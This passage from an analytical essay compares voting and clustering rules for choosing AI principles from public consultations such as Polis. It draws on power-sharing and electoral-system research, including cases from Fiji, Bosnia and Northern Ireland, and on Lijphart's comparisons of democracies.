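- Three A and two B statements: the 22 members of B who like the shared statements would approve more on 83% of the lists, and they need more than 78%, so they can block the proportional list too.

The lists in the core contain one or two A statements, one or two B statements and one to three shared ones. In this example, the core therefore excludes the majoritarian list, the cross-group list and the exactly proportional one, leaving mixtures in which no large coalition gets very little. A list can satisfy one of the two criteria and fail the other, because justified representation lets a coalition claim a place on the list, while the core lets it reject the whole list.

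These results depend on how one counts the options. If each of the 21 possible combinations of A, B and shared statements counted once, regardless of how many lists it covered, the five shared statements would survive, because the 27 excluded members of A would prefer only 71% of the options, just short of the share they need to block. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say that the distribution of options must be broadly acceptable to the voters. For AI principles, whoever writes the statements largely determines that distribution, so a group could increase its power to block by submitting many similar statements.

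### Tests on simulated preferences

Chooi and colleagues measured how far the results of various rules were from the core. Their measure, the critical epsilon, is roughly the share of participants one would have to ignore in every coalition before no coalition could block the winner, so the best score is zero.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answer as synthetic personas, which are written descriptions of imaginary Americans. In each run, the model wrote 100 statements on a political topic and ranked them on behalf of 100 personas. Each voting rule picked a winner using only 20 of the statements and 20 of the personas, but the researchers judged that winner against all 100 statements and all 100 personas. They did 40 runs for each of six topics.

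| Rule | Abortion | Average of the six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption, which finds a statement in the sample's core | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking | 0.0075 | 0.0026 |
| Schulze, the Habermas Machine's rule | 0.0108 | 0.0047 |
| Instant runoff, which eliminates one statement at a time | 0.0203 | 0.0128 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.0180 |
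| Plurality, which counts first choices only | 0.0865 | 0.0337 |

Veto by consumption came close to zero even though it used only a fifth of the statements and a fifth of the voters. On every topic, plurality did worse than picking a statement at random. The order of the rules was similar on real preference data from PrefLib, a public collection, where they used all the votes.

The figures for Schulze somewhat weaken the case against the Habermas Machine. Schulze is a majoritarian rule and guarantees minorities nothing, but on abortion its average winner would be safe from any veto if only about 1% of the participants were ignored. The statements it chose from were not compromises, since each persona had written its own. For a developer who cares more about typical results than guarantees, the simpler Borda count would also do nearly as well as the veto rule.

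Having a language model write the common-ground statement was less reliable. When GPT was given only the topic, its statement on abortion had a critical epsilon of 0.01 with the full range of personas. With only conservative personas, this rose to 0.28, worse than the 0.18 for a random choice. Giving GPT descriptions of the 20 sampled personas lowered it to 0.11, while veto by consumption stayed at about 0.001. The statements GPT wrote from the topic alone apparently suited a general audience but failed badly with a less typical one.

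All the rankings in these main tests came from a language model role-playing as people, and real people may disagree in less predictable ways. Ranking is also more work for participants than approving or rejecting statements one at a time. Each sampled person must find their least favourite statement. They can do this by comparing two at a time, but with hundreds of statements that could take hundreds of comparisons.

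## Who decides what counts as a group

Group-informed consensus and max-min agreement both use approval rates within groups, so someone has to define the groups before anyone can calculate either score. Countries that share power between groups face the same problem, and Lijphart distinguishes two ways of dealing with it. Under predetermination, a constitution or agreement names the groups in advance. Lebanon's National Pact of 1943, for example, reserved the presidency for Maronite Christians and the office of prime minister for Sunni Muslims. Under self-determination, groups form through politics as people vote for whichever party they like, and proportional representation gives each party seats in proportion to its votes.

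Lijphart prefers self-determination because ethnic allegiances can change. He contrasts the rigid classifications of Lebanon and Cyprus with Malaysia's flexible coalition of ethnic parties, which he thinks worked much better. John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary similarly distinguish corporate consociation, which guarantees power to groups with a fixed ethnic, religious or linguistic identity, from liberal consociation, which gives it to whatever groups win support in elections.

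Even the liberal version makes an assumption about who the groups will be. Horowitz (2014) observes that supporters of consociationalism expect ethnic parties to represent ethnic groups in severely divided societies.

### People outside the recognised groups

Bosnia's constitution names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples" and calls everyone else "Others". The presidency has one member from each constituent people, and the upper house has five from each. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, therefore could not stand for either. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* that this was discrimination. The court accepted that the rules had helped to end a war, but did not accept that this still justified excluding everyone else. More than a decade later, Bosnia's politicians had not changed the rules.

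Bosnians declare their own affiliation, so either man could have become eligible by calling himself a Bosniak, Croat or Serb. Choosing from a fixed list therefore falls short of self-determination.

Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly also choose from a fixed list, and those who designate themselves as "other" have a weaker vote. The 2022 election produced 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. If all 90 voted on a measure that needed cross-community support, 23 unionists could block it on their own, because fewer than 40% of unionists would then support it. The 18 others could not block anything that the unionists and nationalists supported.

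Designations can also decide close votes. In November 2001, David Trimble fell just short of the unionist majority he needed to be re-elected First Minister. Days later, three members of the Alliance Party, which is neither unionist nor nationalist, redesignated themselves as unionists, and he won.

Agarin (2019) argues in *Minorities in Consociational Power-Sharing* that power-sharing settlements favour groups able to disrupt the peace. Smaller groups keep their individual rights and benefit from the end of violence, but have little influence over policy. He grants that there is a pragmatic case for this after a war. A consultation on AI principles has no armed groups to satisfy, so its organisers need another reason to recognise one group and not another.

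### How Polis forms groups

Polis derives groups from the votes instead of naming them in advance. In the calculation Small and colleagues describe, the software records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If a participant has not voted on a statement, the software fills the gap with the average of other people's votes on that statement. It leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes, because their data would consist almost entirely of averages.

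The next step is principal components analysis. In a consultation with 275 statements, each participant's votes are a point in a space with 275 dimensions. The method finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. In the example with groups A and B, the first direction would run from people who approve the A statements to people who approve the B statements. Each participant's positions along the two directions become coordinates on a flat map. People who voted on few statements land near the middle, so the software moves them outwards, doubling the distance from the centre for someone who voted on a quarter of the statements.

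The software then sorts the points into groups by k-means clustering. This method starts with *k* centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats until the groups settle. Polis first makes up to 100 small clusters, then combines them into two to five groups. The best number of groups is the one that places participants closest to their own group relative to the others. The software adopts a new number only after it has come out best four times in a row, which stops the display from changing constantly.

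In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) objects to each step. Filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. Principal components analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data. K-means minimises the total squared distance between participants and their group's centre, which can leave some people in a group whose centre is far from their views. He suggests looking at fair clustering methods, which add requirements for how well the groups represent people.

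Early votes can also influence the final groups, because Polis starts each calculation from the previous one. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis consultations and, where possible, recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone.

| Number of groups | Consultations, as Polis reported | Consultations, as recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
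| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 114 | 112 |

The recalculated number of groups differed from the reported number in 42 of the 112 consultations, and was higher in 33 of those. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated numbers are better. But he could not reproduce the reported groups from the public data, so a participant who doubts the grouping has no way to check it.

The software also never looks for fewer than two groups, even if everyone broadly agrees. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the experiment by Anthropic and CIP. The two groups there may reflect a real division, but Polis would have reported at least two anyway. Their sizes, 708 and 386, add up to 1,094, although the sample had 1,002 people. Gelauff notes that Polis can count one person as several participants if they clear their cookies, which might explain the difference.

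Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, questions whether Polis finds consensus at all. She argues that its developers treat consensus as a pattern for software to detect in the votes, whereas older theories of deliberation treat it as something people achieve by talking. She quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a Dutch civic association that stopped using Polis after one trial. Polis had reported consensus among statements that seemed to him unrelated in substance.

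Connor found no other public criticism like de la Rive Box's, and the developers did not reply to her, so the argument rests mostly on the developers' talks and papers. De la Rive Box's complaint is also less serious for AI principles, since a list can reasonably include unrelated principles about privacy and politeness. Connor's argument seems stronger when applied to the groups, which are self-determined only in the sense that no organiser named them. Members of a Polis group did not choose it, may never learn who else is in it, and cannot dispute the software's account of what they want, whereas voters who support a party know what it stands for and can leave it.

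### Whom each method leaves out

Polis leaves people out of its groups if they cast fewer than seven votes, unless they have voted on every available statement. In Gelauff's data, about a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and only 8.5% came back for a second. Some of that quarter will have qualified for the exception, but most probably had no effect on the groups.

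A small minority's objections can also have little effect on the score when its members are spread across larger groups. Suppose that ten of 100 participants have a disability and reject a statement that would make the model harder for them to use. Six are in group A, which has 60 members, and four are in group B, which has 40. Everyone else approves. Approval is 90% in both groups, so the statement scores 0.81, well above the lowest score that Huang and colleagues accepted. If the organisers had treated the ten as a third group, that group's approval rate, and therefore the score, would have been zero.

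Organisers can protect such people by asking about personal traits, if they know which ones to ask about. Hafid and colleagues used data in which participants described themselves as very liberal, slightly liberal, moderate, slightly conservative or very conservative. These labels identify political minorities but not disabled people, and someone whose views fit none of the five must still pick one, much as Sejdić and Finci would have had to. Hafid and colleagues warn that this approach requires sensitive information and depends on its quality. Some information may also be unavailable. Huang and colleagues could not balance their sample by race because they relied on a survey company's demographic data, which did not include it.

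Grouping people by their votes and grouping them by declared traits both hide disagreement within a group. Grouping by votes should hide less, because members have voted in similar ways, whereas two people who call themselves moderates may agree on very little about AI. Declared traits are more useful when a principle has different effects on people who otherwise vote alike.

### How the number of groups changes the result

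Group-informed consensus tends to fall as groups are added, so a fixed threshold is harder to meet when the software finds more groups. The table shows the score of a statement with 85% approval in every group, and the approval a statement would need in every group to reach 0.723, the cutoff in the experiment by Anthropic and CIP.

| Groups | Score with 85% approval in each | Approval needed in each to score 0.723 |
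|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 94% |

Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the length of the list rather than the score threshold. A developer who wants a fixed threshold could take the square root of the score with two groups, the cube root with three, and so on, so that a statement with 85% approval in every group always scores 0.85.

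Even with this correction, splitting or merging groups can still change which statements win. Suppose group A has 60 members and group B has 40, and A then splits into two halves with identical approval rates.

| Statement | Approval in A | Approval in B | Score with everyone in one group | Score with A and B | Score with A split in half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
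| Y | 90% | 65% | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Y wins with one group, X wins with two, and Y wins again with three, although nobody changes their vote. The split helps A because its approval rate now counts twice. A faction that expects to lose therefore has a reason to seek recognition as two groups, and its opponents have a reason to resist.

Max-min agreement is less sensitive to this kind of split. It ranks X first with either two or three groups, because splitting a group into parts with the same approval rate does not change the lowest rate. But if 95% of one half of A and 45% of the other approved of X, the split would lower X's score from 0.70 to 0.45, and Y would win. Dividing a group can never raise the minimum, since at least one part must have an approval rate no higher than the whole group's.

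If everyone is in one group, both scores equal the overall approval rate, so statements are selected by total approval. If every participant is a separate group, a statement scores 1 on both measures when approval is unanimous and 0 otherwise. The number of groups may look like a technical setting, but by looking for between two and five, Polis places itself somewhere between majority rule and unanimity.

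### Rules that need no named groups

Quota rules and the proportional veto core protect any large enough set of people with similar preferences, even if no one has identified them as a group. Both are closer to Lijphart's self-determination than Polis's clustering is, because people gain a claim through their own votes and don't first have to belong to a group.

Under justified representation, whoever sets the length of the list also sets the minimum size of a protected group. On a list of five statements, the quota is 20 participants, so the ten disabled participants have no claim to a place. On a list of ten, the quota is 10, so they would have a claim if they all approved the same statement.

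Designers who want to help small groups may not have to name them. *Minority Over-representation through Seat-cap Imposition and Regressive Representation* considers election methods, such as caps on seats, that give minorities more than their proportional share while letting them define themselves. A selection rule can have a similar effect. If a consultation has groups of 90 and 10 people and must choose five statements, proportional approval voting gives every place to the larger group. If a participant's second approved statement added 1/4 to the score instead of 1/2, the third 1/9 instead of 1/3, and so on, the smaller group would get one place.

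Rules without named groups still depend on who takes part. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, so no rule could have represented them. Uneven recruitment can also change a group's representation. If only half of B's 40 members had joined the consultation, there would have been 80 participants and a quota of 16, and B's claim under extended justified representation would have fallen from two places to one. Uneven recruitment affects scores that give groups equal weight less. If the missing members were typical of B, its approval rate for each statement would stay the same, and so would the scores.

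Every rule also depends on which statements are available. In the open-ended consultations that Gelauff studied, organisers kept adding participants' statements but rejected about 45% of those submitted. No group can claim a place for a rejected statement. The median participant voted on only 15% of the available statements, so many like-minded people never voted on the same ones. A group large enough to meet the quota could share an opinion and still have no claim, because it did not appear in the votes.

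Polis's method of choosing which statement to show next further disadvantages unpopular opinions. According to Gelauff, a statement supported by all of its first ten voters has 121 times the priority of an otherwise equal statement opposed by all of its first ten. If the first ten people to vote on a minority's statement oppose it, other members of that minority may never get the chance to vote for it.

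## Electoral incentives for cross-group appeal

A selection rule may influence which statements people submit. If participants know that a statement needs support from both opinion groups, they have a reason to write something both groups could accept. The corresponding approach to elections, which political scientists call centripetalism, is to design them so that politicians need votes from outside their own group. Its best-known advocate is Donald Horowitz, who disagrees with Lijphart about how divided countries should vote.

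### Moderation before the election

Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, presents the disagreement between consociationalists and centripetalists as one about timing. Consociationalists would elect every group's party by proportional representation and then require the parties to govern together. Centripetalists want moderate parties from different groups to voluntarily form a coalition before the election and win a majority together.

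Horowitz objects to guaranteed power-sharing because it lets a party enter government without moderating. Fiji's 1997 constitution entitled any party with 10% of the seats to a share of the cabinet. Bogaards, in *Consociationalism and Centripetalism*, cites Horowitz's argument that this gave parties less reason to form coalitions early, because a small party could campaign on exclusionary ethnic claims and still join the cabinet. Proportional selection similarly lets groups A and B each win places on the list without any approvals from the other.

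Centripetalists rely instead on vote pooling, in which politicians seek support outside their own group to win, and voters exchange votes across group boundaries. Horowitz prefers the alternative vote, in which voters in a single-member district rank the candidates. If no one has a majority of first preferences, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer each of those votes to the voter's next choice, repeating this until one candidate has a majority.

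Fraenkel and Grofman (2006), in *Does the Alternative Vote Foster Moderation in Ethnically Divided Societies?*, set out Horowitz's case for the alternative vote in three steps. Few voters give their first preference to another ethnic group's party, but they may give such a party a lower preference, and are more likely to do so if it is moderate. Parties that want those lower preferences then have a reason to soften their positions. Moderate parties can also offer concessions, which makes it easier for them to agree on exchanging preferences, and these agreements should lead to lasting coalitions.

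Vote pooling requires each district to contain enough people from a second group to make their preferences worth seeking. Horowitz never gave a minimum, though he expected the system to work in a hypothetical Sri Lankan election in which Tamils were 10 to 12% of the voters. The majority group must also have more than one party, because a single party would not need votes from outside the group. Bogaards adds two conditions from later work by Benjamin Reilly, another centripetalist: an uncertain result and some moderate sentiment among voters.

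### How a moderate can lose

Fraenkel and Grofman doubt that these conditions are enough. They imagine a district with two groups, modelled on Fiji's Indian and indigenous Fijian populations, each with a radical and a moderate party.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Radical Fijian | Moderate Fijian | Moderate Indian | Radical Indian |
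| 21% | Moderate Fijian | Radical Fijian | Moderate Indian | Radical Indian |
| 34% | Moderate Indian | Radical Indian | Moderate Fijian | Radical Fijian |
| 15% | Radical Indian | Moderate Indian | Moderate Fijian | Radical Fijian |

The radical Indian party is eliminated first, and its votes transfer to the moderate Indian party, which then has 49%. The moderate Fijian party is now last with 21% and is eliminated next. Its votes transfer to the radical Fijian party, which wins by 51% to 49%, although 55% of voters ranked a moderate party first. The moderate Fijian party would have beaten any of the others head to head, including the winner by 70% to 30%, but too few voters ranked it first for it to avoid elimination.

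Fraenkel and Grofman conclude that the alternative vote reliably helps moderates only where most voters already support them and where voters rank parties by how close the parties' positions on the ethnic issue are to their own. Responding to an earlier version of their model, Horowitz argued in *The alternative vote and interethnic moderation* (2004) that its assumptions were extreme and unrelated to how parties and voters behave in divided societies. In *The Merits of Neo-Downsian Modeling of the Alternative Vote* (2007), Fraenkel and Grofman accused him of misdescribing their results and greatly exaggerating the evidence from around the world.

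Approval votes on statements avoid this problem because no statement is eliminated for having too few first choices. If everyone in the table approved all the parties except their last choice, both moderate parties would have 100% approval. But if they approved only their top two, no vote would cross the ethnic divide. A rule that rewards cross-group approval therefore works only if participants will approve statements they find merely acceptable.

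### Fiji's experiment

Fiji was the first country to adopt the alternative vote for national elections specifically to reduce ethnic conflict. About 52% of its people were indigenous Fijians and 44% were Indian. Voters from particular ethnic groups filled 46 of the 71 seats in parliament, and mixed electorates filled the other 25, known as open seats.

Two multi-ethnic coalitions contested Fiji's 1999 election. One consisted mainly of the governing indigenous Fijian party and the largest Indian opposition party, which had negotiated the new constitution together. The mainly Indian Fiji Labour Party formed the other with two smaller Fijian parties. Labour won 37 seats, an absolute majority, with less than 2% of indigenous Fijians' first preferences. Its leader, Mahendra Chaudhry, became the country's first Indian prime minister. Horowitz described the result as a success for vote pooling.

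Fraenkel and Grofman found that some 92% of voters had ticked a single party and let its officials rank the others. In the two districts that gave Labour its majority, the decisive transfers came from a Fijian party that opposed the new constitution and had ranked Labour second from last and the governing party last. The votes crossed the ethnic divide because of a shared wish to remove the government.

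In May 2000, indigenous Fijian extremists led by George Speight overthrew Chaudhry's government. At the 2001 election, held under the same electoral system, a hard-line Fijian party came first and formed the government, and Speight won a seat while in prison.

| | 1999 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate parties' share of first preferences | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Moderate parties' share of seats | 32.3% | 4.2% |
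| Share of transfers that went from moderate to radical parties | 50.1% | 39.8% |
| Share of transfers that went from radical to moderate parties | 14.6% | 12.4% |

Moderates won a smaller share of seats than of first preferences in both elections, so Fraenkel and Grofman argue that proportional representation would have served them better. The 1999 figures depend on their decision to count Labour as radical. They based this mainly on its attitude to the constitutional settlement, but Chaudhry had signed the final proposal, and the party campaigned on class and living costs. If Labour counted as moderate, the 1999 election would look much more like the success Horowitz described. The 2001 result is harder to dismiss, because parties that had formed a "moderates' forum" helped elect hard-liners by ranking Labour last.

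The coup itself is weak evidence against the alternative vote. Fiji had a coup in 1987, before it adopted the system, and another after the 2006 election, when the main parties of both communities had been sharing power for eight months.

Horowitz has blamed flaws in Fiji's version of the system, especially the small number of open seats and the lack of ethnic balance within them. Fraenkel and Grofman answer that the open seats had plenty of cross-ethnic voting, with such transfers making up 70% of the total in 1999 and almost half in 2001. I find this persuasive. The incentive to exchange votes seems to have worked, but it did not lead the parties to agree.

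### Papua New Guinea and Northern Ireland

Papua New Guinea has many small clans, so a candidate's own clan is rarely large enough to win a district. The country used the alternative vote for three elections before independence, and *The alternative vote and ethnic accommodation* (Reilly, 1997) found that those elections supported Horowitz's theory. According to *What has limited preferential voting changed in PNG* (2022), they seemed more cooperative and less violent, and they provided the best serious evidence available when the country decided to return to preferential voting in 2002.

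The new version, limited preferential voting, came into use at the 2007 national election. Reformers hoped for more peaceful elections and members with broader support. Devpolicy's *Assessing the shift to limited preferential voting in Papua New Guinea* (2015) draws on observers' reports from 2007 and 2012, which found that money played a huge part in both elections. Candidates can apparently seek another clan's second preferences by buying them as well as by moderating their positions.

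The Lowy Institute reported 28 deaths during the 2022 campaign, down from 70 during the 2017 campaign, and attributed the fall partly to candidates' efforts to win second and third preferences. But the 2017 election used the same voting system, so the system alone can't explain the fall.

Northern Ireland elects its Assembly by the single transferable vote, a proportional system in which voters rank candidates. Because each district has several seats, candidates need fewer votes to win and have less reason to seek support outside their own community. Mitchell (2014), in *The single transferable vote and ethnic conflict*, studied terminal transfers, the votes passed on when a party has no candidates left in the count. Before the 1998 peace agreement, hardly any crossed between unionists and nationalists. From 1998 to 2007, an average of 32% of terminal transfers from the Ulster Unionist Party,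 the more moderate unionist party, went to the moderate nationalist SDLP, and 13% of the SDLP's went to the Ulster Unionist Party.

Mitchell sees these transfers as a sign that the system may suit some divided societies. But Northern Ireland used the same system in 1982, when almost no votes transferred across the divide. The system made vote pooling possible, but something else must have made voters willing to do it. Bogaards identifies two likely influences in Mitchell's account: the level of polarisation and how well the power-sharing cabinet was cooperating. If he is right, consociational institutions were partly responsible for the centripetal behaviour.

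A broader comparison gives centripetalists little support. In *The Ethnic Implications of Preferential Voting*, Coakley and Fraenkel (2017) examined seven divided societies that have used such systems, including these three, and found little evidence that preferential voting encourages moderate parties. It may favour them where districts have few seats, voters must rank candidates and parties direct the preferences, but it may equally favour large parties or produce erratic results. By 2018, Reilly himself, whom Bogaards quotes, had come to describe the record of centripetal electoral systems as mixed.

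### Lijphart, O'Leary and systems that mix the two

According to Fraenkel and Grofman, Lijphart's main reply to Horowitz is that the alternative vote and first past the post give parties "exactly the same incentives to compromise". Under first past the post, sympathetic parties can pool votes by agreeing that the weaker one will stand aside. In Malaysia, for example, Malay, Chinese and Indian parties formed a coalition under first past the post before independence, because the leading Malay party needed Chinese votes to hold off a Malay rival. Horowitz himself uses Malaysia as a leading example of vote pooling.

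He also describes how the arrangement deteriorated as the Malay parties gained influence over district boundaries. The boundaries increasingly packed Chinese voters into a few large districts where their votes counted for less. A consultation is similarly vulnerable if anyone can change the opinion groups, because the incentive to seek B's support disappears once B no longer counts as a group.

McGarry and O'Leary credit power-sharing, rather than vote pooling, with much of the moderation in Northern Ireland. Parties there receive ministries in proportion to their seats. McGarry and O'Leary think this encouraged hard-line parties to moderate, because they could win more ministries by attracting moderate voters within their own community. Bogaards considers this explanation plausible but untested. The same rule could also have discouraged parties from appealing to the other community, and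 one study he cites found that parties had given such appeals little thought.

Bogaards argues more broadly that many countries combine the two approaches. Burundi's constitution reserves 60% of seats in the National Assembly for Hutu and 40% for Tutsi, and every party must put forward a multi-ethnic list. The shared lists lead Hutu and Tutsi politicians to seek votes together, while the fixed shares guarantee both groups seats.

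Combinations can also fail. In one half of Bosnia, Bosniaks and Croats can both vote for the Croat member of the presidency. When the Bosniak majority elected Željko Komšić, Croat parties complained that he did not represent Croats. Bogaards calls this "uni-directional vote pooling", because only one group influenced the other's choice.

### Where bridging belongs

Bridging means ranking statements by approval among people who usually disagree, as group-informed consensus and max-min agreement do. When applied to votes already cast, it resembles a consociational veto. But Bogaards observes that a group veto becomes centripetal when a country uses it to elect people, because candidates need support in every group that could block them. Northern Ireland's Assembly elected its First Minister under such a veto until 2007, so David Trimble needed a majority of unionists in 2001.

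A Swiss election rule uses almost the same formula as Polis. The canton of Bern reserves a seat in its government for a politician from its French-speaking region, the Bernese Jura. Since 1994, the canton has multiplied each candidate's share of the vote in the Jura by their share in the whole canton and taken the square root. A candidate with 60% in the Jura and 20% in the canton scores about 0.35, and one with 30% and 45% scores about 0.37. The German-speaking majority cannot simply choose the minority's representative, as a majority can in Bosnia, but a candidate with no support from that majority does badly.

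Whether bridging acts as a veto or an incentive therefore depends less on the formula than on whether anyone can respond to it. Suppose a member of group A writes a statement that all 60 members of A and no members of B approve. She could reword it so that 50 members of A and eight members of B approve. Under total-approval selection, she would lose two approvals. Under group-informed consensus, her score would rise from 0 to 0.17, so she would have a reason to reword the statement if she knew the rule, cared about winning and had a chance to revise.

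### Authors in a one-off consultation

Politicians usually meet all three conditions. Most participants in a single consultation probably meet none of them.

Even if organisers explained the formula, someone writing a statement on Polis would have to guess how to appeal across groups. Polis forms its groups from the votes, so the writer can't know in advance which groups there will be or what divides them, whereas a Fijian politician knew which voters were Indian. Reading other people's statements gives the writer only a basis for guessing.

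Participants also have less at stake than politicians, who may lose their jobs if they misjudge the voters. Paid participants normally receive the same amount whether or not their statements make the list, and the list itself may have no effect. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence AI, and the funded projects included those of Konya and colleagues and Fish and colleagues. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) notes that the results were not binding and quotes Marci Harris of the civic organisation POPVOX, who calls such exercises "market research" when nothing is at stake. Some participants will still care about the outcome because they have strong views about AI.

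Revision is the least realistic condition. An author could in principle submit a second, more conciliatory version after seeing how people voted, but Gelauff found that few Polis participants come back for a second session. Bridging in a one-off consultation can therefore find statements that happen to have support on both sides, but it gives almost nobody a reason to write them.

Language models could do the rewriting instead, as in the Habermas Machine, which does not depend on any participant's ambition. In this respect, the Habermas Machine is closer to the centripetal ideal than a vote on participants' own statements.

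### Repeated and public processes

The incentives for cross-group appeal may be stronger in a process such as vTaiwan, which ran a consultation on Uber in 2015 and has held others since. Participants can learn from earlier rounds what kind of statement succeeds, and those who follow an issue for weeks have time to try new wording. In the Uber consultation, taxi and Uber drivers also had their livelihoods at stake.

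Yet vTaiwan does not treat the vote as the decision. According to Moats and Ganguly, its representatives told a workshop that they use the statements only as a starting point for in-person negotiations. A group can hold back its concessions for those negotiations, much as a party in a power-sharing system can save its compromises for the cabinet. vTaiwan therefore resembles Bogaards's mixed systems more than pure centripetalism, since it looks for cross-group agreement in the votes and then bargains over the rest. How far participants moderated their statements to win support is an open question, and answering it would require comparing early and late statements by the same people.

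Higher stakes also give voters a reason to vote tactically. In Fiji, parties ranked last the opponent they most wanted to defeat, whatever its policies. Members of group B could similarly withhold approval from every statement they associate with A, including ones they find acceptable, so that their own preferred statements rank higher. The people with the strongest incentive to write conciliatory statements may also vote least sincerely on other people's statements.

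### The problem of vague wording

An author who wants support from both sides can offer a real compromise or write something too vague to disagree with. Approval votes do not distinguish between the two. Suppose a specific statement has 95% approval in group A and 50% in group B, while a vague one has 75% in each. The specific statement wins on total approval, 77% to 75%, but the vague one wins on group-informed consensus, 0.56 to 0.48.

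Moats and Ganguly worry that values become less useful as they become more universal. Their example is the Meaning Alignment Institute, one of the ten OpenAI-funded teams. Its chatbot repeatedly asked participants why they would want a course of action, until they reached underlying values that people from different political camps might share. Republicans and Democrats may agree that the wisdom of elders is important, but it is unclear what a language model should do with that. Moats and Ganguly argue from this example and did not measure whether cross-group support makes statements vaguer.

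Fiji offers a political parallel. In 1999, Labour and its Fijian allies exchanged preferences without agreeing on sensitive questions such as leases on native-owned land or the ethnicity of the prime minister. The alliance began to break up within days, as soon as Chaudhry announced that he would become prime minister. His partners had agreed to defeat the government, but each had apparently made a different assumption about who would replace it.

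Opposing groups can still agree on something specific. Both sides of the Uber consultation, for example, supported liability insurance, a requirement that an official could check. Participants may be more tempted to settle for vague principles when the subject is AI, because they often cannot foresee the situations in which a principle will apply.

Before adding each leading statement to the list, organisers of a consultation could test whether its supporters in groups A and B agree on more than the wording. They could use the method of Case Law for AI, another of the ten teams, which showed people particular situations, such as a user asking how to remove a guest who has overstayed, and asked them to choose between possible responses. The team could vary details such as the user's state or the length of the guest's stay. If supporters in the two groups choose different responses, the statement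 has left the decision to the model or its developer.

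## How the kinds of democracy perform

The dispute between centripetalists and consociationalists is mainly about keeping the peace. Comparisons of majoritarian and consensus democracy also cover other results, such as economic policy and the quality of government. The conventional view is that there is a trade-off, because proportional elections and coalition governments represent people better, especially minorities, but one-party majority governments act more decisively and so govern more effectively. In 1896 A. Lawrence Lowell called it an axiom that effective policy-making requires a one-party majority cabinet.

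Lijphart (2012), in *Effective Government and Policy-Making*, suspects that people accepted this for so long because it seemed too obvious to need testing. He also finds the reasoning weaker than it looks. Fast decisions can be bad, and his example is the poll tax, a local tax that a one-party British government introduced in the 1980s with disastrous results. Governments that alternate between left and right may also keep reversing each other's policies, even if each policy is coherent.

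### Lijphart's test

Lijphart compared up to 36 long-standing democracies on 17 measures of government performance. Some were economic statistics, and others were expert ratings such as the Worldwide Governance Indicators. He estimated how a country's score on the joint-power dimension, which covers cabinets, parties, elections and interest groups, affected each measure. He controlled for economic development and population size, removed extreme outliers and left the five smallest countries out of most of the economic comparisons.

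His estimates give the effect of a difference of one standard deviation on the joint-power dimension. The average consensus democracy and the average majoritarian democracy are about two standard deviations apart, so doubling an estimate gives roughly the difference between them. The table gives the doubled figures for some of his results. The t-value is the size of an estimate relative to its uncertainty.

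| Measure | Average consensus democracy compared with average majoritarian democracy | t-value | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness (−2.5 to 2.5) | 0.25 higher | 1.75 | 36 |
| Control of corruption (−2.5 to 2.5) | 0.36 higher | 1.92 | 36 |
| Inflation, 1981–2009 | 3.0 points lower | 2.43 | 26 |
| Unemployment, 1981–2009 | 3.6 points lower | 1.93 | 20 |
| Growth per person, 1981–2009 | 0.1 points higher | 0.46 | 28 |
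| Growth per person, 1991–2009 | 0.3 points lower | 0.79 | 31 |
| Budget balance, 2003–2007 | 1.0 points higher | 0.95 | 28 |

Consensus democracies did better than majoritarian ones on 16 of the 17 measures, and nine of these differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. The exception was economic growth from 1991 to 2009, where the majoritarian advantage was not significant. The difference in government effectiveness is slightly larger than the gap between France (1.59) and Spain (1.40).

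The nine significant results are weaker evidence than they seem. Four are for inflation, measured in two ways over two overlapping periods, and two are for corruption. Lijphart also used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect in only one direction and so have a lower threshold for significance. With 36 countries, a t-value of about 1.7 is significant at the 5% level, while a two-tailed test would require just over 2. A one-tailed test makes sense when nobody seriously expects the opposite result, but here that was the conventional expectation. Under two-tailed tests, only the four inflation results would remain significant.

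Lijphart thinks it debatable whether consensus democracies are better at making policy in general, but he considers it proven that majoritarian democracies are not better. His evidence fits the first judgment well, but "proven" is too strong for a comparison of 36 countries. Still, these figures offer very little support for majority rule.

He repeated the analysis for the divided-power dimension, which includes federalism and independent central banks. Almost all the effects were very weak. Even inflation had no clear connection with this dimension, which is surprising because central banks are made independent partly to control inflation.

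### Representation

The other half of the conventional view has stronger support. In *The Quality of Democracy and a "Kinder, Gentler" Democracy*, Lijphart (2012) applied the same method to 19 measures of democratic quality. Consensus democracies did better on all of them, and 11 of the results would be significant at the 5% level even under two-tailed tests.

Women's share of seats in parliament was about nine percentage points higher in the average consensus democracy than in the average majoritarian one. Voter turnout was about six points higher, although this result was significant only at the 10% level. Income inequality was lower. The estimate in Lijphart's table implies a difference of about seven points on the Gini index, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 100, but his text gives a difference of more than nine.

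Several of these measures overlap. For example, the Economist Intelligence Unit's rating of political participation includes women's seats in parliament, which Lijphart also counts separately. The comparison has no direct measure of how well ethnic or religious minorities are represented, because these minorities differ too much between countries, so Lijphart uses the representation of women as a proxy. But parties can nominate more women without giving any minority more influence, so this is weak evidence about a group that the majority persistently outvotes.

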